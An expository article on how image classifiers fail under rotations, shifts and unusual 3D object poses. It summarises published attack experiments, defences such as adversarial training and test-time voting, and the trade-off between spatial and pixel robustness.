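# How Adversarial Inputs Exploit Image Classifiers' Assumptions about Orientation, Lighting and Scene Structure

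## What an image classifier takes for granted

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "fire truck" or "sofa". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learn from large collections of photographs. Most of those photographs show an object the right way up, in decent light and in a place where such objects usually are, and the networks come to rely on these conditions. An adversarial input is one that someone chooses to make a model answer wrongly. The usual kind alters individual pixels. Another kind breaks one of the conditions the network relies on. Someone turns the picture or the object, moves the light or changes the surroundings, and the label changes even though a person still recognises the object.

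### Classifiers and vision-language models

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, and the most probable label is its answer. During training, a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the correct label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss.

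Much of the research on the subject takes both its photographs and its list of labels from ImageNet, a collection of web images sorted by the noun categories of the lexical database WordNet. As Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the name refers to two datasets. The full collection holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most researchers use a subset with 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, and "ImageNet classifier" normally means a network trained on that subset.

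A vision-language model relates images to text. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and raises the similarity of the N true pairings while lowering that of the N² − N false ones. To classify a picture, the user writes the candidate labels as text and picks the one most similar to the image. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. Other vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words. A web collection the size of CLIP's is far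 more varied than ImageNet, but its photographs still reflect the habits of the people who take them.

### The default prior

Different scenes can produce the same photograph. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, give the example of a circle in an image. Several objects could have produced it, but a sphere is the sensible interpretation because it is a common shape and looks much the same from many viewpoints. Bayes' rule makes this reasoning exact by combining how well each explanation fits the image with how probable that explanation was beforehand.

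*The Informed Sampler* (2014) divides the hidden causes of an image into variables of interest, such as which objects are present, and nuisance variables, such as light sources and shadows. For a classifier the variable of interest is the label, y. Everything else that fixes how the object appears (its pose, the camera position, the light, the background) goes into the scene parameters, φ. With x for the image, Bayes' rule reads:

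p(y|x) ∝ p(y) ∫ p(x|y,φ) p(φ|y) dφ

The term p(y) is how common the class is, and p(φ|y) is how common a set of scene parameters is for that class, for instance how often fire trucks appear upside down. The likelihood, p(x|y,φ), measures how well the image fits an object of class y under those parameters. The integral adds up the fit over every possible scene, weighting each scene by how common it is for the class, and the ∝ sign means the results still need rescaling to sum to one. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) uses an integral of the same form and describes the computation as trivial in concept but prohibitive in practice.

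A classifier's default prior, p(φ|y) in the formula, is what it in effect assumes about pose, light or scene before it uses the evidence in an image.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this term can matter. Its two labels come from *Strike (with) a Pose*, by Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), where both are among a classifier's answers to vehicles in ordinary and odd poses. In the example, fire trucks and fireboats are equally common, so p(y) drops out. An image fits "fire truck, upside down" with likelihood 0.9 and "fireboat, upright" with likelihood 0.1, and fits everything else too badly to count. If upside-down trucks have a prior of 0.001 and upright boats a prior of 0.9, the truck scores 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 and the boat 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The boat's score is 100 times higher, although the image fits the truck nine times better. If upside-down trucks instead have a prior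 of 0.2, the truck scores 0.18, twice as much as the boat, and the answer changes from boat to truck once more than one truck in ten is upside down.

If only one truck in a thousand is upside down, "fireboat" is the better guess in the first case. It becomes a poor guess when somebody turns trucks over on purpose, because their poses then no longer follow the frequencies the prior is based on.

The likelihood matters as well. If the likelihood of the image given a boat had been only 0.00001, the truck would have been 100 times as probable as the boat, even with the prior of 0.001. So when a network mislabels an upside-down truck, the cause may be a strong prior against the pose or a poor ability to tell trucks from boats in that pose. The wrong label alone doesn't show which, and the two probably occur together, since a network trained on very few upside-down trucks has had little chance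 to learn what one looks like.

A trained network classifies images as if upside-down trucks were rare, but it doesn't store this formula. Yuille and Kersten explain that neural networks typically learn p(y|x) directly, and that because the best decision depends only on that quantity, there is arguably no need to learn a prior and a likelihood. An engineer could replace 0.001 with 0.2 in an explicitly Bayesian program and leave the rest alone, but a network has no such entry to edit, so the engineer has to change the training data, the architecture or the input. Yuille and Kersten count the flexibility of explicit models in their favour, and cite an edge detector whose Bayesian design made it easy to adapt from house interiors to countryside.

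### Where the priors come from

A classifier's default assumptions depend on how people take photographs, which altered copies of images engineers add during training, how the network is built, and what the loading software does to a file before the network receives it.

Photographers mostly face their subject. *Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk et al., 2022) remarks that few people would photograph a television while crouching on the floor behind it. Photographers also centre their subject. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Object size and position were heavily biased across the dataset. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) observes that people stand upright when they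 take pictures, which makes height in the frame a useful clue, since the sky is at the top and the sofa is on the floor.

The same paper tested whether object detectors would cope better with shifted images in aerial photographs, which lack the photographer's bias. The detectors did somewhat better, but the bias did not appear to be a major factor. Ordinary testing does little to expose this bias. According to *Corner Cases* (2025), researchers usually resize a test image and crop it to the centre, where the photographer put the object.

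Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images, changes the priors a classifier learns from photographers' habits. Mirroring images left to right is common because a mirrored street still looks like a street, and the copies make left-facing trucks as frequent as right-facing ones. Upside-down trucks remain as rare as they are in the original photographs, since mirroring top to bottom is uncommon. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with only one augmentation, a random square crop.

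What a network learns from augmentation can also fail to extend beyond the kind of picture that photographers typically take. Random crops show a network the same picture at many slightly different positions, which should teach it to ignore position. Azulay and Weiss tested this by shifting images by a single pixel and counting how often the top label changed. The rate was near zero for images that closely resembled the training photographs, but approached 30 percent for unusual images.

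A network's architecture determines which changes to an image it can handle without learning to. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a pattern should produce the same response wherever it appears. The filters do not rotate, so the architecture gives no similar guarantee for rotated patterns. Even the guarantee for shifted patterns is weak, because most convolutional networks discard part of their responses at several stages to save computation. Azulay and Weiss calculated that one such network, InceptionResNetV2, is exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600.

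Convolutional networks also get information about position from the edges of the image. Engineers usually surround the image with zeros so that the filters fit at the border, and those zeros mark where the border is. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) froze trained networks and taught a small add-on module to recover vertical position from their internal features. The module's output had a correlation of 0.95 with the true position when it used features from ResNet-152, 0.82 with features from VGG16, another convolutional network, and 0.13 with only the raw image. Vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, encode position explicitly by cutting the image into patches and adding a position code to each. Some versions of CLIP use this design. A position code has no built-in preference for sky at the top, but the network can use it to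 learn that preference from the training photographs.

Many cameras store an upright photograph sideways, with a tag that records how to rotate it for display. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, found that most of the official loaders they checked for 3D scene reconstruction models ignore this tag. A network can therefore receive a sideways picture with no adversary involved.

### The adversary's problem

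An adversary who knows or guesses these priors looks for scene parameters that violate them. Let θ stand for the network's weights, L for the loss, and x_φ for the picture that results from scene parameters φ. The adversary's problem is then:

max over φ in S of L(θ, x_φ, y), provided that a person would still give the label y

S is the allowed set, such as all rotations up to 30 degrees or all positions of a lamp within a room. Mucsányi and colleagues add that a full description of an attack must also state the adversary's goal and knowledge. The adversary knows the network's architecture and weights in a white-box attack, but only observes inputs and outputs in a black-box attack.

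Alcorn and colleagues did a version of this with a 3D renderer, a program that draws a picture from a description of a scene. Their φ contains the object's shape, texture and pose, the background, the camera and the light. They varied only the pose, which takes three numbers for rotation and three for position, and searched for the one that gave a chosen wrong label the highest probability. With only six numbers to set, an adversary can try poses at random. The researchers also tried following the slope of the loss, which they either estimated by nudging each number and watching the output or computed through a renderer designed for the purpose. An ImageNet classifier failed on most poses of familiar objects.

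The condition about the person is hard to make precise, since nobody has a formula for what people recognise. Most research on adversarial inputs avoids this problem by keeping the change tiny. In a small pixel perturbation, the adversary may change each pixel value by at most some small ε, so that a person sees no difference. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attack depends on coordinating the changes to all of them. Turning an object over, by contrast, is a large change that anyone can see, and it requires no access to the digital image.

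Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that pixel attacks are much of a practical threat, because someone who can tamper with an image between the camera and the network might as well change the network's answer directly. They regard attacks on physical objects as more realistic. They also note that pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel can produce a large distance that nobody notices, while people may see faint noise on a smooth surface even though the distance is small. A network that withstands every small pixel perturbation is therefore not guaranteed to withstand a rotation, which changes the pixels by much more.

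### Average case and worst case

A classifier's accuracy under changes to the scene depends on how the changes are chosen. Average-case accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly when each change is drawn at random from the allowed set. Worst-case accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when each image is given the change in the set that is most harmful to it. The gap can be large. If the set contains ten angles, and a classifier gets every image right at nine of them and wrong at the tenth, its average-case accuracy is 90 percent and its worst-case accuracy is zero.

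Average-case accuracy is a suitable measure for accidental changes, such as those from a crooked camera. When an opponent chooses the change, worst-case accuracy is more suitable, but it is harder to measure because a search may miss the most harmful change and make the classifier look safer than it is. Azulay and Weiss's count of one-pixel failures is an average-case measure because they applied a fixed shift instead of searching for one that would fool the network.

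Adversarial training tries to raise worst-case accuracy by training on the most harmful changes that a search finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a problem with two nested parts. Written for scene parameters, it is:

min over θ of E[ max over φ in S of L(θ, x_φ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their correct labels. The inner maximum is the adversary's problem again. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the images the adversary has just found. In practice, for each batch, the training procedure searches for a harmful version of each image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. Data augmentation instead draws φ at random, so it lowers the average loss but may leave the loss high at a rare bad angle.

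If training could drive the inner maximum close to zero, no change in S would fool the network on those images. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and it depends on the search finding the worst of them. For pixel perturbations, Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that the search is reliable. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Poses are easier to sample because they have only six dimensions, but Alcorn and colleagues found that the loss varies very irregularly across them, so a search that follows the slope can easily stop at a bad pose before finding the worst one.

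## Rotating and shifting a photograph

The easiest scene parameters to change are the rotation and position of a finished photograph. Three numbers describe the change: the angle of in-plane rotation, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much an adversary can lower a classifier's accuracy by changing only these three numbers. They revised the paper in 2019 and tested networks of that period, so their scores don't describe current systems.

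### The attack

The attack first rotates the image by an angle θ around its centre, then shifts it by δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

After a rotation or shift, the new positions usually fall between pixels, so the program blends neighbouring values to fill in the grid. It fills with black any corners the picture no longer covers. The attacker is allowed to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to roughly 10 percent of its size in each direction.

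Engstrom and colleagues used the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels square. The largest shift was 3 pixels for both of these and 24 pixels for ImageNet, where the images were 299 pixels square. The researchers used a small convolutional network to classify the digits and ResNets to classify the photographs, with ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

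The experiments used three methods to search the allowed rotations and shifts. Gradient search starts at a random angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift, then takes 200 small steps in the direction that increases the loss, which requires white-box access. Worst-of-k draws k settings at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of each image. Worst-of-k and grid search need only the network's outputs, so a black-box adversary can run them.

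The grid search tests angles 2 degrees apart and, on ImageNet, shifts 12 pixels apart, so it can miss a harmful setting between two grid points. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most the accuracy found by the grid search.

### What a small turn costs

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the networks with standard training.

| Dataset | Untouched | One random change | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Full grid |
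|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is much lower in the worst case than on average. A random turn and shift lowered the digit network's accuracy by only 5 percentage points, but the network misclassified nearly three quarters of the digits in at least one setting of the grid. On CIFAR-10, almost every photograph was misclassified in at least one setting.

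Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On CIFAR-10, grid search reduced accuracy to 66 percent with shifts alone and 25 percent with rotations alone. On ImageNet, the figures were 60 and 45 percent. Combining the two reduced accuracy further, because some images were classified correctly under every rotation alone and every shift alone but misclassified under a combination.

Ten random tries already fool the network on many images, but on fewer than a full grid search does. If a share q of the allowed settings fools the network on an image, ten random draws find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 89 percent for q = 0.2 but only 10 percent for q = 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues found that only a few grid points caused an error for most images, while a fifth or more did for a significant minority. Ten tries therefore find an error on most images in that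 minority but miss the errors on many other images.

### Why following the slope fails

The gradient search took two hundred steps and used full knowledge of the network, but it did only about as well as a single random change. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 62.7 percent after the search, slightly higher than the 60.9 percent after one random change. On ImageNet, the two accuracies were practically equal.

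Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images to see why the search had gone wrong. The surface had many separate peaks, many of them low, so the search can stop at a point where the network still gives the right label. On MNIST they saw fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the search has no slope to follow. The angles that fooled the ImageNet network were also scattered. An image might be misclassified at one angle, classified correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassified again.

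Mądry and colleagues found that the final losses of pixel attacks cluster together, which suggests that gradient search gets stuck less often in these attacks. A pixel attack can move in many thousands of directions, so a search that is stuck in one can usually still increase the loss in another. Rotating and shifting an image involves only three numbers, which leaves few ways around a dip in the loss. However, having so few numbers also makes exhaustive search practical, since it takes only 775 tries per image, while a grid over 150,000 pixel values would be infeasible.

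Testing a defence with only the gradient search can overestimate its robustness. On the CIFAR-10 network, the gradient search found a worst-case accuracy of 63 percent, while the grid search found one below 3 percent.

### The borders

A rotation also pushes part of the picture out of the frame and leaves black corners. Either might cause the errors even if the network handles orientation well.

To test whether lost content caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images padded with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame. Grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8 to 6.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6 to 15.4 percent on ImageNet. Keeping the whole picture in view gave no protection on ImageNet, where accuracy under grid search was about half what it was without the padding.

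The canvas is black, however, so the black corners could still be causing the errors. For CIFAR-10 they therefore also filled the gaps with a mirror image of the neighbouring picture. Compared with black filling, this raised accuracy under random changes from 60.8 to 66.4 percent but lowered it under the grid from 8.1 to 5.4 percent. The 8.1 percent is higher than the 2.8 percent in the main experiment, but the network fails on more than 90 percent of images with either filling, so black corners can't be the main cause.

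How the corners were filled did affect what networks learned from augmentation, and some of what they learned applied only to the kind of border they had trained on. A network trained on rotated and shifted images with black corners reached 59.9 percent accuracy on the grid when the test images also had black corners, but 40.6 percent when they had mirrored ones. Networks trained on mirrored corners did better on mirrored corners than on black ones.

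### Why convolution does not prevent it

The harm from shifts is more puzzling than the harm from rotation, because convolution ought to handle shifts. Suppose a filter detects part of an object, and the network sums the filter's responses over all positions. If the object moves, the responses move with it and their sum stays the same. A network that worked like this throughout would be exactly invariant to shifts, except for effects at the image's borders.

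Azulay and Weiss trace the failure to subsampling, the step that discards some of the responses. With a stride of 2 the network keeps every second one. Take a row of seven responses from a detector that fires only when its part is exactly in the centre of its view:

| Step | Part at position 4 | Part at position 3 | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
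| Keep positions 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 and 1 |

Moving the part by one pixel changes the detector's output from zero to a full response, so any later layer that relies on the detector receives evidence of the part in only one of the two positions.

Under the sampling theorem of signal processing, samples preserve a signal only if they are at least twice as frequent as its fastest oscillation. A single sharp spike contains very fast oscillations, so the usual remedy is to blur before sampling. Azulay and Weiss blur both rows with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which gives 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0. Sampling at the same positions now leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so the sum no longer depends on where the part is.

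In a neural network, the nonlinear step after each filter undoes the benefit of blurring. If that step lets through only responses above 5, the first row becomes all zeros and the second keeps its 6. The sums differ again, even though the blur was adequate for the sampling. Azulay and Weiss tested networks that another researcher had built with blurring before each subsampling step. When they shrank a photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label still changed about 15 percent of the time.

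Measurements inside ordinary networks fit this account. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the features of successive layers and shifted the input by one pixel. With features from early layers, the label changed less than 5 percent of the time, and the rate rose with depth as the subsampling steps accumulated. They also trained a small network for CIFAR-10 without subsampling. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as its counterpart with subsampling, at around 80 percent, but this approach requires too much computation for large images.

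Training on random crops doesn't fix this, because a network can reach zero training error by ignoring shifts only in pictures framed like its training pictures. Besides comparing typical and unusual photographs, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the photograph on its background. At about 220 pixels, close to the size the networks were designed for, a one-pixel shift changed the label roughly 10 percent of the time. At about 100 pixels, where the object's size was less usual, the same shift changed the label roughly 30 percent of the time.

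Making a classifier tolerate shifts doesn't make it tolerate rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes a change to pooling that made a network much more tolerant of shifts but brought no such gain on images rotated by 20 degrees.

### Three defences

Engstrom and colleagues first tried the obvious defence of training on randomly rotated and shifted copies. They then tried worst-of-10 training, an approximate form of adversarial training. For each image, this draws ten random changes, runs the network on all ten, and trains on the one with the highest loss. Searching a full grid of changes would be more thorough but would multiply the training time by hundreds. Ten tries multiply it by about six, according to Engstrom and colleagues, or about five, according to *Training or Architecture?* (2021).

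The third defence works at test time and needs no change to the training. The program makes several copies of the image, each with a random rotation of up to 15 degrees and a random shift of up to 5 percent, and returns the label that most copies receive. The idea is that an adversary has picked a rotation and shift that happen to fool the network, and moving away from them often restores the right label.

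The table gives the accuracy under grid search, in percent, with the accuracy on untouched images in brackets.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 (99.3) | 2.8 (92.6) | 31.4 (76.0) |
| Random augmentation | 95.8 (99.5) | 58.9 (90.0) | 32.9 (66.0) |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3 (99.5) | 69.2 (91.3) | 52.8 (76.1) |
| Voting only | 18.8 (98.7) | 7.9 (80.4) | 40.2 (73.2) |
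| Augmentation and voting | 95.3 (99.4) | 69.7 (92.7) | 44.5 (72.4) |
| Worst-of-10 and voting | 97.0 (99.4) | 77.3 (93.4) | 56.5 (74.9) |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem for digits and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by less than 2 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10 points. It helped more in the average case, raising accuracy under a random rotation and shift from 63.4 to 68.6 percent.

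The augmented ImageNet network's 10-point loss is odd, because worst-of-10 training also uses altered images and lost nothing. If the augmented network was simply weaker, that explains part of the 20-point advantage of worst-of-10 training, but not all of it. Under grid search, the worst-of-10 network kept 69 percent of its accuracy on untouched images, while the augmented network kept 50 percent.

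Voting worked best on networks trained on rotated images. Without such training, it made the digit network worse and lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unmodified photographs by 12 points, probably because the extra rotations produce images unlike any in the training set. For example, if the adversary has already rotated an image by 30 degrees, a copy made for the vote can end up at 45 degrees.

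Widening the training range to rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13 percent helped on the two small datasets. Combined with worst-of-10 training and voting, it raised worst-case accuracy to 98.5 percent on MNIST and 81.5 percent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the best result remained 56.5 percent, and an adversary could still fool the best network on a quarter of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly.

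### Spatial and pixel robustness

Adversarial training against small pixel perturbations, already a common defense, did not reliably protect classifiers against rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that it lowered worst-case accuracy under these transformations from 26.0 to 1.2 percent on MNIST and raised it from 2.8 to 6.0 percent on CIFAR-10. When they combined rotations and shifts with pixel perturbations in one attack, the drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each alone. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent.

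Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, make the stronger claim that improving a network's robustness to either rotations or pixel perturbations worsens its robustness to the other. They measured average-case robustness to rotation as the share of images that keep their predicted label after a random rotation of up to 180 degrees. As they trained networks on wider ranges of rotation, the labels became steadier under rotation but easier to change with pixel perturbations. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on the full range, robustness fell by more than 50 percent against pixel attacks that could change each value by at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Conversely, adversarial training with larger pixel perturbations made labels progressively less steady under rotations and shifts. The pattern held on four datasets and for networks with built-in rotation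 symmetry.

They support the claim with a proof about invented data. Each example has one strong coordinate, which agrees with the label with probability p, and a large number d of weak ones. Each weak coordinate leans towards the label by only 2/√d, against noise of size 1, but all of them together give the right label at least 97 percent of the time. An adversary who may move each coordinate by 4/√d can reverse every lean, and from this it follows that:

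error under attack ≥ ((1 − p)/p) × accuracy without attack

Rotation in this model cyclically reorders the weak coordinates. The strong coordinate alone gives an accuracy of p under any rotation, so a classifier that does better than p must use the weak coordinates, which a pixel attack can reverse. With p = 0.6, a classifier that is right on 97 percent of untouched examples is wrong on at least 64 percent of attacked ones.

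The theorem's other direction, that a classifier with high accuracy under pixel attack must do badly under rotation, is much less convincing. Kamath and colleagues draw attention to the case where p is near one half and accuracy under attack is near 100 percent, but no such classifier can exist. Leaving an example unchanged is an allowed attack, so accuracy without attack is at least as high as accuracy under it, and the inequality then keeps accuracy under attack at or below p. The claim that pixel training harms spatial robustness therefore has to rest on the experiments.

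Those experiments don't all agree. Under a random rotation and shift, the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues kept 73 percent of its accuracy on unaltered images, and the standard network kept 66 percent. Pixel training had made the network less accurate overall but no more sensitive to these changes. The experiments covered different ranges of rotation, though. Engstrom and colleagues stopped at 30 degrees, and the harm may appear mainly at larger angles. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) reports results closer to those of Kamath and colleagues. Classifiers trained only on features robust to pixel attacks withstood spatial attacks less well than classifiers trained on ordinary images. A trade-off between pixel and spatial robustness seems common in networks of this period, but there is no good argument that it is unavoidable.

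Training for the two kinds of robustness one after the other doesn't avoid the trade-off between handling rotations and shifts and resisting pixel attacks. When Kamath and colleagues trained a network on shifted images and then against pixel attacks, the second stage removed the gains from the first. In a later version of the paper, *Can We Have It All?* (2021), they propose a curriculum that starts with small rotations and small pixel perturbations together and enlarges both in stages. They report that this improves both kinds of robustness at once, although they aim for the best available compromise rather than an end to the trade-off.

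### Newer networks

Larger training sets and newer architectures have made labels more stable under small shifts, but an adversary can still change some of them. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested several networks on a thousand ImageNet photographs using what they call realistic shifts. They moved a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel image, so that one column of pixels left the view and a new one entered, as when a camera turns slightly. An adversary limited to a one-pixel shift could change ResNet-50's label for 14 percent of the images. The figure was 7 percent for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and 15 percent for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. With shifts of up to 9 pixels, the figures rose to 30, 16 and 35 percent respectively.

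The networks' internal features were less stable than their labels. Shifman and Weiss used each network's features to find the most similar picture to each image among 1,300 of the same class. An adversary could change DINOv2's closest match for 38 percent of the images by shifting the image one pixel. This matters because engineers often build other systems on such features.

One remedy is to use a fixed rule to choose which window of the photograph to classify. The program scores every possible window with a simple filter and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. If the photograph shifts by a pixel, the same window usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. With DINOv2, this cut the share of images vulnerable to a one-pixel shift from 7 to about 1 percent, but accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 percent.

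Vision transformers have a similar subsampling problem. A shift smaller than a patch changes the contents of every patch and moves the object relative to the fixed position codes. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measured the effect with wrap-around shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. The transformer XCiT-Small classified 82.0 percent of ImageNet images correctly, but only 70.9 percent under the worst whole-pixel shift in their grid.

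The researchers then rebuilt the network to remove fine detail before each subsampling step, omit position codes, and use a form of attention that sums over all positions before it compares features, so that a shift leaves the sum unchanged. The rebuilt network needs more computation. Its accuracy was 81.8 percent on untouched images and 81.3 percent under the worst whole-pixel shifts. An earlier method had matched that worst-case figure, but when the adversary could also use half-pixel shifts, it fell to 78.2 percent, while the rebuilt network stayed at 81.1 percent.

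Shifts seem to do less harm in average-case tests. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2's features to divide images into labelled regions and found that a wrap-around shift barely changed the overlap with the correct regions, which went from 0.762 to 0.760. The paper attributes this to a simple classifier learning, with enough training data, to ignore the traces of position in the features. According to the paper, more trouble is likely in fields such as materials science, where labelled data are scarce.

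Recent evidence on small rotations concerns features more than labels. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of original and rotated images in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the image encoder of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The features remained very similar for rotations of up to 30 degrees, the range that Engstrom and colleagues had allowed. This is encouraging, but images with similar features can still receive different labels, and an adversary needs only one angle at which this happens. Searching for such an angle with the same encoders would be a much harsher test.

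## Familiar objects in unusual poses

Turning an object can show its underside instead of the side people usually photograph, whereas rotating a finished photograph leaves the same side in view. Alcorn and colleagues used their 3D renderer to measure how often a classifier fails when a familiar object can appear in almost any pose.

### Millions of random poses

The researchers bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine. The other ten were things that might appear near a road, such as a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. They kept a model only if its renderings looked realistic and Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier under test, recognised it with high confidence.

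The researchers rendered each object upright in 36 ordinary views, turning it in 30-degree steps at each of three distances from the camera. Inception-v3 classified 83.23 percent of these pictures correctly, compared with 77.45 percent of ImageNet photographs.

The researchers then drew three million random poses per object, a million at each of three brightness levels. They took each of a pose's three angles from the full circle. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, as when a car turns a corner, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09 percent of the poses correctly.

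Sampling pitch uniformly from the full circle overrepresents extreme orientations. A third of the draws point the object's nose within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down, compared with 13 percent if every orientation were equally likely.

### Searching for a particular mistake

An adversary may want the classifier to give one specific wrong label. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues chose the 50 wrong labels that random poses had produced most often, and made 50 attempts to produce each one. Every attempt began with ten random poses at each of 30 distances. The program kept the pose that gave the target label the highest probability.

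From there, the researchers compared further random search with their two ways of following the slope of the loss. The nudging method, known as finite differences, renders the object twice for each pose parameter w:

∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

Here h, the gap between the two settings, was 0.001. The program stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, so that 359 degrees lies next to 0. This gives nine numbers instead of six, so each step needs 18 renderings. The alternative was a differentiable renderer, which smooths the abrupt changes at an object's edges so that the program can calculate the slope directly.

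Random search produced the target label in a median of 78 percent of attempts, finite differences in 92 percent, and the differentiable renderer in 32 percent. The differentiable renderer gave noisy gradients, but it also produced lower-quality images under slightly different lighting, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others.

Searching by gradient worked much better here than it had for Engstrom and colleagues, whose search on rotated photographs did about as much harm as a single random change. It probably helped that this search began at the best of 300 random poses instead of at an arbitrary setting, as theirs did.

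### How much of the failure is due to size

The drop from 83 to 3 percent reflects changes in distance, framing and background as well as orientation. In the set-up with the differentiable renderer, which the researchers matched closely to the main one, the object was 2 to 30 units from the camera. If the distances were drawn evenly, half of the draws put the object more than 16 units away, where it looks less than an eighth as wide as it does at 2 units. Only the object's centre had to stay in the frame, so much of a nearby bus could be outside the picture. The background also changed from white in the ordinary views to grey in the random ones.

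Size clearly mattered, since the poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly were mostly close to the camera. But Alcorn and colleagues also ran the random search on five balls, and the results suggest that size wasn't the main problem. A ball looks much the same from every side, so rotation barely changes its appearance, while its distance and position vary as much as before. Inception-v3 misclassified only 4 to 5 percent of the poses of three soccer balls, compared with 47 percent for a volleyball and 48 percent for a ping-pong ball, where it often made a sensible mistake such as "golf ball". If distance and cropping had caused most of the failures, Inception-v3 should have failed often on the soccer balls too. Soccer balls are an easy case, though, because their black and white pattern may stay recognisable at sizes where a minivan does not.

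In another experiment, the researchers took 100 random poses of each object that the network had classified correctly, then redrew one of the six pose parameters 100 times while keeping the other five fixed. The table gives the typical share of new poses that the network misclassified and the typical smallest change that caused an error.

| Parameter changed | Misclassified (%) | Smallest misleading change |
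|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42 | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69 | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83 | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81 | 9.17° |

Rotating an object about one axis, at a distance where the network had just recognised it, caused an error in roughly 70 to 80 percent of draws. Orientation would therefore have produced a high failure rate even if no objects had appeared tiny. Changing only the distance caused errors about as often, so the 97 percent failure rate reflects large effects from both orientation and distance.

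The error rate also depends on how finely ImageNet divides its labels. It separates minivans from minibuses, police vans, moving vans and beach wagons, and any confusion among them counts as an error. The network recognised the jeep in 0.29 percent of its poses and the minivan in 0.66 percent, but the street sign in 26 percent and the umbrella in 50 percent. The average over all 30 objects is about 7 percent, more than twice the median. Confusion between similar vehicles can't explain all the errors, because the typical object received 240 different wrong labels with a probability above 0.7.

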